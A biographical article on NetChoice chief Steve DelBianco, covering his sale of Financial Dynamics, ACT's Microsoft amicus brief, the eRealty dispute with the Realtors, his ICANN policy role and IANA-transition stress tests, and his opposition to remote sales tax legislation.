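# Steve DelBianco: from IT consulting to leading the NetChoice trade association

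## How did DelBianco move from IT consulting into technology lobbying?

Steve DelBianco is the president and chief executive of NetChoice, a trade association in Washington whose members include Amazon, Meta and OpenAI. Companies pay a trade association to represent their shared interests to governments, courts and the public. Competing firms can use one to take a common position on a tax bill or a proposed regulation and share the cost of arguing for it. DelBianco founded an information technology consulting firm, sold it in 1997, and helped start two technology policy groups, the second of which was NetChoice.

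Most public information about DelBianco's early career comes from short biographies that he or NetChoice supplied. A company filing, government documents and news reports support parts of the story. The filing also probably identifies the buyer of his firm, which the biographies omit.

### Financial Dynamics

DelBianco studied engineering and economics at the University of Pennsylvania and then earned an MBA at Wharton, its business school, according to *Steve DelBianco*, the profile on NetChoice's website. The Congressional Internet Caucus' *Speaker Biographies*, written for a 2006 conference, credits him with twenty-five years in marketing, management and technology services, which would put the start of his career around 1981. It gives no founding date for his company, Financial Dynamics.

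Financial Dynamics sold computer consulting, mainly for clients' finance and marketing work. Demand for such services grew quickly in the 1990s. Jeffrey Covell's company history *Ciber, Inc* describes how corporations cut whole departments during the recession early in that decade and then lacked the staff to finish their own computer projects, so they hired outside specialists. According to the Congressional Internet Caucus biography, DelBianco led the firm through successive changes in technology, from personal computers to Windows, then client/server database tools (programs on desktop machines that use data stored on a central one), and finally the internet and e-commerce. He also ran marketing and business development and managed the largest account. By 1997 the firm had revenues of over $20 million.

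He sold the company that year. ITIF's *Steve DelBianco*, an older profile on the website of a Washington technology think tank, and NetChoice both describe the buyer only as "a national firm". The buyer was very probably CIBER, a Colorado computer consultancy that, as Covell recounts, had grown from $13 million in sales in 1989 to more than $150 million in 1996, largely by buying smaller firms. CIBER's *Form 10-Q* (1998), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator, records a merger on November 24, 1997 with Financial Dynamics, Inc. of McLean, Virginia. The filing does not name DelBianco, so the match rests on the company's name, the year, and the town, where his biographies also place him.

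CIBER issued 1,128,054 shares (adjusted for a later stock split) and took on substantially all of Financial Dynamics' liabilities in exchange for all of its assets. Two days later, CIBER issued shares in another merger at a stated value of about $21.70 each. At that price, the stock it gave for Financial Dynamics was worth roughly $24 million, though the filing does not show how much any one owner received.

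The filing also does not confirm the $20 million revenue figure, because it combines Financial Dynamics's revenues with those of two other firms that joined CIBER that autumn. Together, the three had revenues of $35.2 million in the year to June 1997 and $10.9 million in the following quarter. The $20 million figure is consistent with those totals, but its only source is DelBianco's biography.

DelBianco's company, Financial Dynamics, was unrelated to the London communications company of the same name. Adweek reported that the London company bought Dittus Communications, a Washington advocacy and public affairs firm, so the two are easy to confuse given DelBianco's later career in lobbying.

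### ACT and the Microsoft case

The first of the two policy groups was the Association for Competitive Technology, or ACT, founded in 1998. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Biography* of DelBianco says he helped start it but doesn't say what he did. By 2006 he was its vice president for public policy while also holding the top job at NetChoice. The Congressional Internet Caucus biography says he set the policy agenda and spoke to the media for both groups.

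Microsoft was a member of ACT, and ACT's best-known early work was defending the company in court. The US government and 19 states had accused Microsoft of using its monopoly in desktop operating systems to crush rival web browsers, above all Netscape's Navigator. In November 1999 the judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson, issued findings of fact holding that Microsoft was a monopoly. He also asked each side to choose a "friend of the court", an outside party that submits legal argument. Microsoft chose ACT, which filed a 45-page brief on January 31, 2000 (Computerworld, 2000).

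The Association for Competitive Technology (ACT)'s brief, *As Amicus Curiae In Support Of Defendant Microsoft Corporation's Proposed Conclusions*, described ACT as representing over 9,000 companies, most of them small or medium-sized. That number included businesses that belonged only indirectly, through another industry association that had joined ACT.

ACT's brief assumed, only for the sake of argument, that the judge's findings were correct, and then argued that they did not add up to a violation. Computerworld took this as agreement with the judge about the monopoly, and found it surprising. ACT argued that antitrust law forbids conduct that destroys competition, but not hard competition that hurts a particular rival, even by a lawful monopolist. It then tried to show that Microsoft had not shut Netscape out. Navigator's users had more than doubled, from 15 million in 1996 to 33 million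 at the end of 1998. America Online, by far the largest internet access provider, had picked Microsoft's browser over Netscape's, and kept it even after agreeing to buy Netscape. Microsoft had also improved its browser and added it to Windows at no extra charge, which pushed Netscape to stop charging for its own.

ACT also argued more broadly in the brief that courts and agencies are badly placed to decide which features a product should have, and that the market corrects businesses' mistakes better than judges' mistakes. Jackson ruled against Microsoft that April. The brief does not establish what part, if any, DelBianco himself played in the case.

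Meanwhile, he was also building connections in Virginia's state government. According to his Congressional Internet Caucus biography, the only source for these posts, Governor Jim Gilmore appointed him in 1999 as a director of the state's Economic Development Partnership. He chaired the committee that selected a new executive director and had become vice chairman of the board by 2006. By then he had also spent about five years on the advisory committee of Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, working on privacy, computer crimes and emerging technologies. Those subjects were close to his paid work, since he was also speaking for two industry groups on spyware and consumer protection.

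### eRealty and the Realtors

DelBianco experienced a fight over regulation firsthand through eRealty.com, an online real estate brokerage. He was an investor and board member, according to the U.S. Department of Justice biography. The CBS programme *60 Minutes* went slightly further in 2007, reporting that he had helped launch the company in Texas in 1999. The programme's text, CBS News' *Chipping Away At Realtors' Six Percent*, is the main account of what happened to the company.

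The dispute concerned how Americans sell houses. A seller usually pays a commission of around 5 to 7 percent of the price, which the seller's agent and the buyer's agent split. Agents find homes through a multiple listing service, a local or regional database in which brokers pool their listings. Only brokers have direct access to it. An online broker has almost nothing to show customers without those listings. If it can display them on a website, its agents do much less driving and it can charge less.

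eRealty's first trouble came from the regulator in Austin, which adopted a rule that effectively barred the company from listing houses on its site. "They sued us for breaking the rule they created," DelBianco told CBS News. eRealty won that case. Then in 2003 the National Association of Realtors, the trade association of the established agents, issued rules that threatened to block internet discounters from the listing services. By DelBianco's account the threat was enough: existing investors stopped paying in, and new ones would not answer the phone.

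The programme said on air that eRealty went "belly up", but a later editor's note corrected this. Prudential Real Estate Affiliates had bought the company, at a loss to its investors of about $33 million. Both that figure and the explanation for the failure come from DelBianco, who was one of the investors. An internet start-up of that period could have struggled to raise money for other reasons.

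DelBianco's business loss became part of his policy work. In October 2005 he testified as executive director of NetChoice at a public workshop on competition among real estate brokers, held by the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department. The thirteen people who testified also included a past president of the Realtors' association and the head of the Texas Real Estate Commission. The agencies' report, *Competition in the Real Estate Brokerage Industry* (April 2007), raised concerns about state laws that ban rebates to home buyers, agreements among brokers, and limits on access to listing information. It also treated discrimination against brokers' listing websites as an obstacle to competition. The agencies thus shared much of DelBianco's worry about the general problem. But they said they did not necessarily endorse what any workshop participant had told them, so the report does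 not confirm his account of how eRealty ended.

In a May 10 post on NetChoice's site (NetChoice, 2007), DelBianco announced that the report quoted him and that *60 Minutes* would broadcast its segment that Sunday. He described eRealty as a start-up "crushed" by the Realtors' rules, and urged the Realtors to allow price competition in their own ranks or risk losing business to outsiders who did not have to follow those rules. On the programme, he said that the only real objection to eRealty was the cut in commissions. When the interviewer raised the Realtors' argument that agents gather the listings and so should be able to withhold them, he answered that a seller pays an agent to market the home to as many buyers as possible, and that hiding it from online brokers defeats the purpose.

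The Realtors objected strongly to the broadcast. Inman, a real estate news service, reported that their magazine complained of "the empty chair treatment" because the association had twice offered spokesmen for interviews and the programme had used none of them. One of the association's vice presidents wrote to CBS News that commissions are negotiable and average 5.1 percent, that the association does not govern the industry, and that no national listing service exists. CBS conceded the last point but added that there were about 1,000 local services and that association members controlled 80 percent of them, which was what mattered to a company like eRealty. On commissions, it cited a critique of the 5.1 percent figure, which came from the 500 largest brokerages, and a government study that put the usual rate at 5 to 7 percent. None of the letter's specific corrections, as CBS reported them,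 concerned DelBianco's story. By then the Justice Department had sued the association, calling its listing policies anticompetitive. The association denied this and suspended the policies until the case was over.

DelBianco's complaint concerned a different kind of conduct from the one ACT had defended in the Microsoft case, although the two positions can look inconsistent. ACT had argued that a dominant company may make life harder for its rivals, but it was defending a single firm that had improved its own product. The Realtors' rules came from an association of competing brokers acting together to decide who could use a shared database. ACT's brief had also stopped short of defending conduct that eliminates competition, and the Realtors' rules, as DelBianco described them, did that. Each position also served a financial interest, since Microsoft belonged to ACT and DelBianco had invested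 in eRealty.

### The launch of NetChoice

eRealty had already joined with other companies to lobby before the Realtors issued their 2003 rules. It was a founding member of NetChoice in 2001, and so was ACT. DelBianco therefore had ties to two of the founders, which fits the Justice Department's statement that he helped to start the group, although neither of two news reports from the launch mentions him.

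InternetNews.com's *E-Commerce Lobby Formed* lists fourteen founding members of NetChoice. eBay and the travel site Orbitz were the best known. Four were associations: ACT, the Electronic Commerce Association, the Electronic Retailers Association and the Information Technology Association of America. The others were mostly small online businesses, including OnlineMetals.com, Network Steel Distribution and BizLand. The list included none of the companies that now dominate discussion of NetChoice, such as Amazon and Meta.

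The group's stated purpose was to defend online businesses against "protectionist legislation or regulation", meaning rules that shield established sellers from internet competitors. Its website collected examples, including traditional moving companies angry about cheaper online rivals whose customers packed for themselves. It also cited an estimate from the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, that such protectionism cost American consumers at least $15 billion a year. NetChoice addressed the same theme in a 2002 report on barriers to e-commerce. At the launch, its spokesman, Brian Lott, said there was no particular "bogeyman" and compared the situation to carmakers facing threats from the makers of horse-drawn buggies. eRealty's troubles in Texas were a clear example of what the group opposed.

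Senator Joseph Lieberman, a Democrat, and Representative Jerry Weller, a Republican, endorsed the coalition. E-Commerce Times' *E-Commerce Giants Launch Free Market Coalition* reported that the launch came as Congress debated whether to extend a moratorium on internet taxes. A day earlier, state governors had told federal lawmakers that they would lose revenue unless they could tax online purchases. The article places the launch on a Wednesday, but the exact date in 2001 remains uncertain.

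NetChoice had no executive director when it launched. Three or four representatives of the founding companies and associations were running it, and they expected to settle on a permanent structure within weeks. The date DelBianco took the job is also uncertain. The earliest dated record of him in the post is the witness list for the October 2005 real estate workshop, about four years after the launch.

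## What did he do at ICANN, and what did he tell Congress about it?

While running NetChoice, DelBianco also spent about fifteen years as a policy officer within ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers. The US government set up ICANN, a California nonprofit, in 1998 to coordinate the internet's names and addresses, so that a name leads to the same place wherever someone types it. ICANN decides which top-level domains (endings such as .com, .org or .uk) exist. It also signs contracts with the registries that run generic endings like .com and with the registrars that sell individual names to the public.

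Companies, engineers, civil society groups and governments all take part in ICANN's decisions, an arrangement known as the multistakeholder model. The Generic Names Supporting Organization, or GNSO, develops policy for generic domain endings. The ICANN Business Constituency describes the GNSO's council as the forum where six constituencies meet to discuss domain name policy. When the GNSO adopts a "consensus policy", every registry and registrar must follow it. Governments advise ICANN's board through a separate Governmental Advisory Committee.

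The Business Constituency represents companies as users of the internet and elects two members of the GNSO council. According to the GNSO's *Commercial Business Users*, the constituency's mission is to make ICANN's policies favor an internet that is safe for business, technically stable, and competitive in registry and registrar services.

### Vice chair for policy coordination

DelBianco was vice chair for policy coordination, the officer who organizes the constituency's written comments on ICANN's proposals and gets its members to agree on them. In his *2024 candidate statement for Steve DelBianco* (2023), he wrote that he had to negotiate compromises among members with differing priorities, and he counted 16 comments and statements from January to November 2023.

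On January 10, 2010, DelBianco volunteered by email to be vice chair for policy coordination of ICANN's Business Constituency (*Steve DelBianco's expression of interest for BC vice chair for policy coordination*). The constituency's *Nominations for BC elections* (2010) recorded one nomination for the post when nominations closed a week later. The results in Hills (2010), *Executive Committee Elections*, dated February 5, list votes only for two other posts, so he very probably took the seat unopposed that February. According to NetChoice's *About Us*, he was the first person to hold it.

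DelBianco stopped being policy chair at some point between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. In his 2023 statement, he hoped to find a new candidate for 2025. A profile that ICANN published for its June 2025 meeting still called him the elected policy chair, but that text may be old. *BC, IPC, ISPCP Officer election results* (Reed, 2025) reported that Segunfunmi Olajide had won the post for the term starting January 1, 2026. According to NetChoice's biography, DelBianco held the post for 15 years, which fits the end of 2024 slightly better.

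DelBianco was able to stay so long partly because the ICANN Business Constituency's charter, which sets one-year terms and normally allows three in a row, makes exceptions when there is no other candidate. He wrote in 2023 that no one else was interested in the job.

He was also active in the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly United Nations meeting where governments, companies and others discuss internet policy. According to ICANN's profile of him, he has attended every one. NetChoice helped launch an American offshoot, the IGF-USA, and he is one of its lead organizers. The UN forum mattered to his work at ICANN because some governments wanted it to take up subjects that ICANN handled.

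### New domain endings

On May 4, 2011, DelBianco testified to a House Judiciary subcommittee about ICANN's plan to let organizations apply for new domain name endings. In 2009 there were 21 generic endings and about 240 country codes, which governments control. In his written statement, *ICANN Generic Top-Level Domains (gTLD) Oversight Hearing* (2011), he recalled telling the subcommittee that year that online innovation did not depend much on new endings, because many new sites and services had appeared under the old ones.

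He made an exception for people who do not use the Latin alphabet, over half the world's population. In November 2009, ICANN had opened a fast track for domain endings in other scripts, but only for country codes. Someone who wanted to reach YouTube entirely in Arabic script would have to use an ending controlled by a government such as Syria's or Libya's, which could restrict who owned names and what their sites contained. DelBianco wanted generic endings in those scripts too. He suggested that ICANN cut its $185,000 application fee for applicants who offered the same ending in additional scripts, since ICANN had acknowledged that evaluating several applications from one applicant would save it money.

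He shared many of other businesses' complaints about the program, but he did not want Congress to impose changes to it. He argued that a law or resolution on specific ICANN policies would support China's complaint that the US controlled the domain name system. He also told ICANN to treat governments better, and called the loss of their support "the largest threat to ICANN's future". Three years later he was more concerned with limiting what governments could do at ICANN.

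### What the US government controlled

Two agreements tied ICANN to the US government. The more important was a contract for the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) functions, which cover the central records of names, numbers and technical parameters that make the internet work as one network. Those records include the root zone, the master list of top-level domains. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, held the contract with ICANN and checked changes to the root zone. Verisign then entered the changes into the system, according to an April 2014 article on the website CircleID.

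The other agreement was the 2009 Affirmation of Commitments, in which ICANN promised to keep its headquarters in the United States and to undergo regular reviews of its performance. Either side could end it with 120 days' notice.

NTIA used its powers lightly. For example, it opposed the adult-content domain ending .xxx but did not block it after ICANN's approval. DelBianco thought the contract mattered mainly because ICANN could lose it. In 2012 NTIA cancelled the bidding for a new contract because ICANN's offer did not meet its tougher requirements, and it gave ICANN the contract only after ICANN made a better offer. He argued that the risk of losing the contract also made ICANN keep its promises under the Affirmation.

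Other governments resented the American role. In 2011 India, Brazil and South Africa called for a new UN body to oversee the organizations that ran the internet's technical functions. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures of US surveillance strengthened the demands for change, though they had nothing to do with domain names.

On March 14, 2014, NTIA announced that it intended to hand over its role to the "global multistakeholder community" and asked ICANN to develop a plan. The plan needed broad support and had to strengthen the multistakeholder model, keep the domain name system secure and stable, meet the needs of IANA's customers, and keep the internet open. NTIA said it would reject any plan that gave its role to governments or an intergovernmental organization.

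The main worry was that ICANN would no longer answer to anyone. Its bylaws required directors to act in the interests of ICANN itself, and the companies and other groups that took part in its work could not remove them. The Business Constituency wrote to ICANN in September 2014 that the issue was trust in future boards after the US had given up its leverage, not trust in the current board.

### The stress tests

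DelBianco testified to a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee on April 2, 2014, less than three weeks after the announcement. In *Ensuring the Security, Stability, Resilience, and Freedom of the Global Internet* (2014), he proposed "stress tests": plausible bad scenarios that people could use to check whether a proposed safeguard would prevent or remedy the problem. He took the idea from software design, where programmers have to plan for users who do something unexpected. He had eight scenarios:

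1. ICANN cancels the Affirmation of Commitments, or ignores the results of its reviews.
2. ICANN gives up its legal presence in a country where people are suing it.
3. Lawsuits or mismanagement make ICANN insolvent.
4. ICANN spends its fees on causes outside its technical mission, such as subsidies for internet access in developing countries.
5. ICANN adds a new ending despite security warnings from engineers.
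6. The governments' committee changes from consensus to majority voting.
7. A majority of governments tells ICANN to suspend an ending, such as a hypothetical .corrupt, whose operator will not remove criticism of governments.
8. A government tells ICANN to redirect a country's ending. Russia might do this with Ukraine's .ua, for instance, if it annexed the rest of Ukraine.

Some of these were close to real events. ICANN failed to act on its own security committee's advice about new domain endings until late 2013, when internet providers and others pressured it.

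One test was a scenario in which the governments' committee adopted majority voting. The committee gave formal advice only by consensus, meaning that no government formally objected, but it could change that rule. A majority of governments might then advise ICANN to restrict free expression, for example, even if the others objected.

As a safeguard, ICANN's board could already reject the committee's advice, but the bylaws then required it to try to find a "mutually acceptable solution" with the committee. This applied even to advice that had only majority support, so the board could end up arbitrating between governments. ICANN would also no longer have the US contract as a reason to resist pressure from other governments.

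The proposed remedy would change the bylaws so that only consensus advice would require the board to negotiate. The committee could still vote by majority and send ICANN the result, but the board would be free to set it aside. Any one government, including the United States, could keep advice from triggering negotiation by objecting to it. NTIA wrote in March 2015 that the consensus test was "both appropriate and necessary" to its condition that governments should not take over NTIA's role.

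DelBianco also applied the method to the new .sucks ending, which had angered brand owners. In May 2015 he turned three of ICANN's decisions about it into tests. ICANN had approved the applicant even though affiliated companies had defaulted on payments to ICANN, had added $1 million in extra fees to the contract, and had later asked national consumer authorities to review the registry's practices. He argued that under the existing rules, the businesses and people who register domain names had no standing to challenge any of these decisions. The proposed powers would let ICANN's community challenge them before an independent panel.

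By May 2015 ICANN's working groups had expanded the eight tests to 26, and by March 2016 there were 37. Each test covered only whether the community would have adequate means to challenge ICANN's response to a scenario, not how likely the scenario was. DelBianco led the group that applied the tests, and it concluded that the new powers were adequate. The check was not independent, because he also represented commercial interests on the larger working group that wrote the accountability plan.

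### From asking for safeguards to backing the plan

In April 2014, DelBianco asked Congress to help design safeguards instead of fighting the transition. He said that the US could not keep its special role forever and that NTIA could extend the contract if the safeguards were not ready.

On May 13, 2015, he gave statements to two House subcommittees. A draft plan existed by then, and he wanted Congress to insist that ICANN accept it as a condition of the transition, which he expected ICANN's board and management to resist. In his statement to the Judiciary subcommittee, *Stakeholder Perspectives on ICANN* (2015), he called this the "last chance to use the leverage we are about to relinquish". He made the same request to the Energy and Commerce subcommittee in *Stakeholder Perspectives on the IANA Transition* (2015), and asked it to have the Government Accountability Office publish its study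 of the risks soon enough to influence the plan.

In June the House voted 378 to 25 for the DOTCOM Act, which included the condition he wanted, and the Senate Commerce Committee also approved it. DelBianco later told senators that 1,500 people at an ICANN meeting in Buenos Aires stood and applauded when he described the bill to them.

The working group published its final plan in February 2016, after more than 200 meetings and calls. The plan created an "Empowered Community" made up of ICANN's main groups, which could veto budgets and bylaw changes, inspect internal documents, remove individual directors, or dismiss the whole board. A court could enforce the power to remove directors. The plan also put the main promises of the Affirmation into the bylaws, so that ICANN could no longer cancel them by giving notice. In March, DelBianco told the House in *Privatizing the Internet Assigned Numbers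 Authority* (2016) that the plan met NTIA's conditions. He said support from Congress had been "invaluable" when ICANN's lawyers and board objected to parts of the plan.

His remaining disagreement with some members of Congress was about timing. At a Senate hearing in May 2016, he said that a long delay would bring more risks than benefits (transcript in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Examining the Multistakeholder Plan for Transitioning the Internet Assigned Number Authority*, 2017). He accepted that a few months might be useful to finish the new bylaws. By his last hearing, on September 14, that work was complete and he opposed any delay. He explained in *Protecting Internet Freedom* (2016) that the new bylaws would take effect only when the contract ended, so a delay could reopen compromises that the groups had accepted only as a package.

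These make six statements, while NetChoice's history counts five hearings on the transition. The difference almost certainly comes from the two hearings on May 13, 2015. DelBianco said that day that he had testified at six hearings on ICANN and internet governance, and in March 2016 he said seven, so he had counted the two as one. In September 2016 he listed four earlier hearings on the transition, which made that month's hearing the fifth. He may have counted by date, or spoken at only one of the two May hearings. All of these hearings are among the 25 congressional hearings that ICANN's profile credits him with.

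### Would governments capture ICANN?

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the opposition in Congress. In May 2016 he and Senators James Lankford and Mike Lee wrote that the plan "significantly increases the power of foreign governments". Cruz then introduced a bill to stop NTIA from letting the contract lapse without an act of Congress.

They had some grounds for this. Governments had only given advice until then, but under the plan their committee could have a vote in the Empowered Community. The board would also need ten votes instead of nine to reject the committee's consensus advice. The working group acknowledged in its own report that some participants thought governments might gain too much influence if their committee joined the community and also lowered its voting threshold. Once the US had given up the contract, it would have no easy way to get it back.

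DelBianco replied that the extra vote was a concession to governments that had fought the consensus rule, and that they had lost more than they gained. Their committee could not vote on whether to challenge a board decision that followed the committee's consensus advice. The board only had to try to reach agreement with them, and could still refuse. The new bylaws also barred ICANN from regulating online content. He pointed out that France's digital minister had complained that the reforms would "marginalize States", and that Russia's representative had objected to ICANN remaining an American corporation. He argued that a delay would help China and Russia persuade other governments that the UN should take over the US role.

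The complaints from France and Russia are good evidence that the plan did not give those governments what they wanted. Government influence could still increase later, but the consensus rule and the limit on the committee's vote answer the most direct version of Cruz's objection.

Critics also thought DelBianco's own scenario far-fetched. The CircleID article argued that governments would need consensus to adopt majority voting, that nine of the board's sixteen voting members would then have to agree with them, and that the operators of the root servers might ignore a suspicious change. DelBianco replied below the article that the committee could change its rules by a simple majority of the members present. Only 61 governments had attended its latest meeting, so 31 votes would have been enough. He was right about the majority, but another commenter noted that the rules also required a 60-day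 consultation and a second vote, which would give opponents time to organize. The stress tests also helped to keep the transition moving. DelBianco wrote that it was better to turn people's worries into tests than to stop the process until someone had answered every question.

The contract expired at the end of September 2016. Seven years later the Empowered Community was using its powers on minor matters. In *Remarks on ICANN Empowered Community Forum last Thursday*, DelBianco told members of the Business Constituency that he was the only person to speak at an October 2023 session on bylaw amendments that might seem trivial. He had praised the board for taking the session seriously, and said it would help him answer critics in Washington who still doubted that the community had any power. Approving small changes shows that the procedure works, but it is much weaker evidence that the community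 could overrule a determined board.

In DelBianco's account, the clearest example of government influence on ICANN since the transition is the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR. He wrote in 2023 that because of the law, businesses could no longer use Whois, the public record of who owns each domain name, to protect customers from deceptive sites. He thought ICANN had interpreted the law too broadly, and hoped that newer European rules would push it to restore access. The consensus rule could not prevent this kind of influence, because the EU did not need the committee's agreement to pass a law.

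### Verisign's interest

In his 2011 testimony, DelBianco said that Verisign was a member of NetChoice but did not mention that it ran .com. In his statements from 2014 to March 2016, he named no members and referred readers to NetChoice's website, but he listed Verisign again in his September 2016 statement. In his 2023 candidate statement, he told the Business Constituency that Amazon, Google and Verisign all operated registries, and that he had no ownership or management role in any company that had, or wanted, a contract with ICANN.

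Some of his positions suited Verisign, the operator of .com. He had doubted the need for new endings, which would compete with .com. He wanted generic endings in other scripts, with lower fees for applicants who offered several versions, and Verisign was an obvious candidate to apply for some. Verisign also made the changes to the root zone, so it had a direct stake in the outcome of the transition. But other members had similar interests. eBay and Yahoo, for example, could use a single global address in Arabic or Chinese without depending on each country's government.

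DelBianco also took positions that were less convenient for a registry. He wanted ICANN to be able to enforce its contracts with registries. In 2016 he told the Senate that if ICANN refused to carry out recommendations for stronger enforcement, registries and registrars alone could not block a community challenge. None of his testimony or ICANN messages shows Verisign directing what he said.

DelBianco's two jobs conflicted. The Business Constituency represents companies that buy domain names and want registries to compete for their business, while NetChoice took dues from the company that runs .com. ICANN's profile of DelBianco says in one sentence that he "protects NetChoice member interests at ICANN" and that he is the constituency's elected policy chair.

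## What has he argued about state laws on online business, taxes and AI?

DelBianco's ICANN testimony is a small part of his record as a witness. NetChoice now says he has testified at 25 congressional hearings and more than 100 state legislative hearings. An undated early biography on ITIF's website listed six congressional hearings and described him as a frequent witness in state legislatures. These counts come from DelBianco or NetChoice. The state total is larger, probably because states write many of the rules that affect online sellers. They license brokers and auctioneers, decide who may sell cars and wine, and levy sales taxes.

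He also represents NetChoice at the National Conference of State Legislatures, which serves legislators of both parties, and at the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC). ALEC is a mostly conservative group in which state legislators and companies work together on model bills for legislators to introduce in their own states. DelBianco sits on its Private Enterprise Board, which represents its private-sector members. The seat gives him regular access to lawmakers from many states, but it is not evidence that he influenced any particular bill.

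### Federal preemption and the 2002 report

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, which lawyers call federal preemption. Congress can specify in a statute which state laws it displaces, or courts can infer this from a conflict between federal and state law. Congress can set a minimum standard and let states go further, or forbid them to go further. It can also bar state rules on a subject without writing federal ones.

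NetChoice was asking for preemption by 2002, when it published *The State of eCommerce 2002*, its report on barriers to e-commerce. According to InternetNews' *A Little Lobbying Music, Please*, a skeptical column about the report, NetChoice claimed that these barriers would cost consumers $32 billion that year and $200 billion over five years. It gave figures for four markets:

| Market | Barrier | Cost in 2002 | Cost over five years |
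|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Limits on direct sales to buyers | Nearly $25 billion | $150 billion |
| Homes | Realtors' conduct and bans on commission rebates | $7 billion | Nearly $46 billion |
| Contact lenses | Efforts to stop patients from buying online | $470 million | $3 billion |
| Travel | Travel agents' tactics and old reservation systems | Not stated | More than $1 billion |

The column quotes DelBianco, as executive director, blaming "old-economy middlemen and their lobbyists", so he had taken the job by 2002, about three years before he testified at the real estate workshop. NetChoice wanted states to drop rules that prevented direct sales. It added that Congress could override state restrictions and spare businesses "a patchwork of state laws", a phrase NetChoice still uses about AI.

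The columnist pointed out that the dollar figures were only estimates and that the choice of markets probably reflected NetChoice's membership, which included Orbitz, eRealty and the lens seller 1-800-Contacts. The columnist also thought many traditional sellers were trying to adopt e-commerce, not stop it, and called the report largely "a war of words and public relations positioning". The members' interests do not make the figures wrong, but cars account for about three quarters of the total, so it depends mostly on one estimate. In their 2007 report on real estate, the federal agencies raised the same concern about rebate bans as NetChoice, which supports its complaint but not the $7 billion figure.

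### Sales tax from distant sellers

Most states require shops to collect sales tax from their customers. In 1967, and again in *Quill v. North Dakota* in 1992, the Supreme Court held that a state could not require this of a seller with no physical presence there, such as a store, a warehouse or staff. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and the Court thought thousands of different local tax rates and rules would burden that trade too much. Customers still owed an equivalent "use tax" on purchases from these sellers, but states rarely enforced it. Amazon, in a statement supporting a change in the law, noted that the Court had invited Congress to settle the matter.

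On August 1, 2012, the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on a bill to do that, the Marketplace Fairness Act. It would have let states require distant sellers with more than $500,000 a year in remote sales to collect tax. DelBianco (2012) opposed it in *Statement of Steve DelBianco*. He said the country had over 9,600 sales tax jurisdictions, up from 7,800 at the time of *Quill*, while the European Union had 27 for its value-added tax. Many states had joined a project to simplify their sales taxes, but he complained that the project had dropped its original promise of one rate per state, and that only 22 of the 46 states with a sales tax were full members.

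He also argued that the states had little to gain. A study NetChoice commissioned put uncollected tax on e-commerce at $4.2 billion in 2010, less than a third of one percent of state and local tax revenue. He thought the costs would fall on small sellers. He cited the simplification project's own finding that a business with under $1 million in annual sales spent 17 cents for every dollar of tax it collected, of which software could save only 2 cents. Silver Gallery, a Virginia shop that made most of its sales online, expected to spend nearly $22,000 to connect "free" tax software to its systems.

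The large chains had stores almost everywhere and already collected tax in most states. DelBianco told the senators that these chains wanted the bill because it would raise their smaller rivals' costs. In a press release that day, he said the bill would do the opposite of creating "marketplace fairness" (NetChoice, 2012).

Supporters of the bill also said they were defending small businesses. In the hearing record, *Marketplace Fairness* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2013), committee chairman Jay Rockefeller complained that shoppers inspected goods in local stores and then bought them online to avoid the tax. He said West Virginia was losing $100 million a year, and that the bill imposed no new tax because buyers already owed the money. The committee's notice of the hearing, *Marketplace Fairness* (2012), put local shops' price disadvantage at 6 to 10 percent. Steven Bercu spoke for an independent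 bookstore in Austin with about 100 employees (*Statement of Steven Bercu*, 2012). Scott Peterson, who represented the states' simplification project, described the work of its 24 states and asked Congress to let willing states collect the tax (*Testimony of Scott Peterson*, 2012).

Rockefeller was right that buyers already owed the tax. DelBianco answered that after an audit, a seller would have to pay any tax it should have collected, even if it could not recover the money from past customers. He also doubted that tax drove many people to shop online, and quoted Amazon's finance chief, who had reported strong growth in places where the company collected it. That weakens the shopkeepers' complaint about price, but it also suggests that small online sellers would lose few customers by charging tax, and that their main loss would be the cost of compliance.

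The 17-cent figure overstates that cost for the sellers the bill covered, because it applies to businesses with under $1 million in sales, many of which the bill would have exempted. His best argument was for a larger exemption. NetChoice estimated that the 500 largest online retailers accounted for 93 percent of the uncollected tax, and the smallest of them had about $15 million in online sales. Congress could therefore have exempted every seller below that size and still given the states most of the money.

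Amazon took the other side. In *Testimony of Paul Misener*, Misener (2012) said that the company had long supported an "even-handed nationwide framework" and wanted the bill to pass. DelBianco said Amazon supported it because it was opening warehouses in more states, would have to collect tax in 14 of them by 2014 anyway, and would benefit if its smaller competitors had to collect it too. NetChoice's members also had a stake. DelBianco named eBay and Overstock among them at the hearing, and eBay wrote on its blog that he would testify "on behalf of small online retailers", many of whom sold through eBay. The Senate passed a later version of the bill in 2013, with the exemption raised to $1 million, but the House never voted on it.

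In 2016 South Dakota passed a law that required out-of-state sellers to collect its tax. The state openly intended the law to make the Supreme Court reconsider *Quill*. NetChoice and the American Catalog Mailers Association sued to block it, while the state sued several large online retailers, including Wayfair and Overstock. The two associations also sued Tennessee in 2017 over a similar regulation.

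The state's own suit, *South Dakota v. Wayfair*, reached the Supreme Court, which ruled for South Dakota by five votes to four in June 2018 and overturned *Quill*. The majority thought the physical presence rule gave distant sellers an unfair advantage and no longer made sense when a company could do so much business in a state online. The four dissenters wanted to leave any change to Congress, and shared DelBianco's concern about what thousands of tax jurisdictions would cost small sellers.

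South Dakota's law exempted sellers with no more than $100,000 in sales and fewer than 200 transactions in the state each year. It also did not apply to past sales, and the state offered free tax software through the simplification project that DelBianco had criticized. The Court cited these features as reasons the law would probably survive further challenge. NetChoice calls them the "Wayfair standards" in its *Policy Positions*, and complains that many states now tax distant sellers without meeting all of them. Treating them as standards is NetChoice's reading of the decision, since the Court did not say that every state had to copy South Dakota. NetChoice also wants states to pay online marketplaces for collecting tax on their sellers' behalf, and wants Congress to impose NetChoice's preferred rules if the states will not adopt them.

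### State laws on frontier AI

NetChoice now makes the patchwork argument about AI, but DelBianco himself does not appear to have published anything on AI law. In October 2025 he was the guest on *How the World Works with Steve DelBianco*, a podcast episode from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. The episode's description lists generative AI and regulation among the topics but does not give his opinions. The positions below are NetChoice's, and its staff signed most of them. DelBianco works with NetChoice's members to set its agenda, so he has some responsibility for these positions even if he did not write them.

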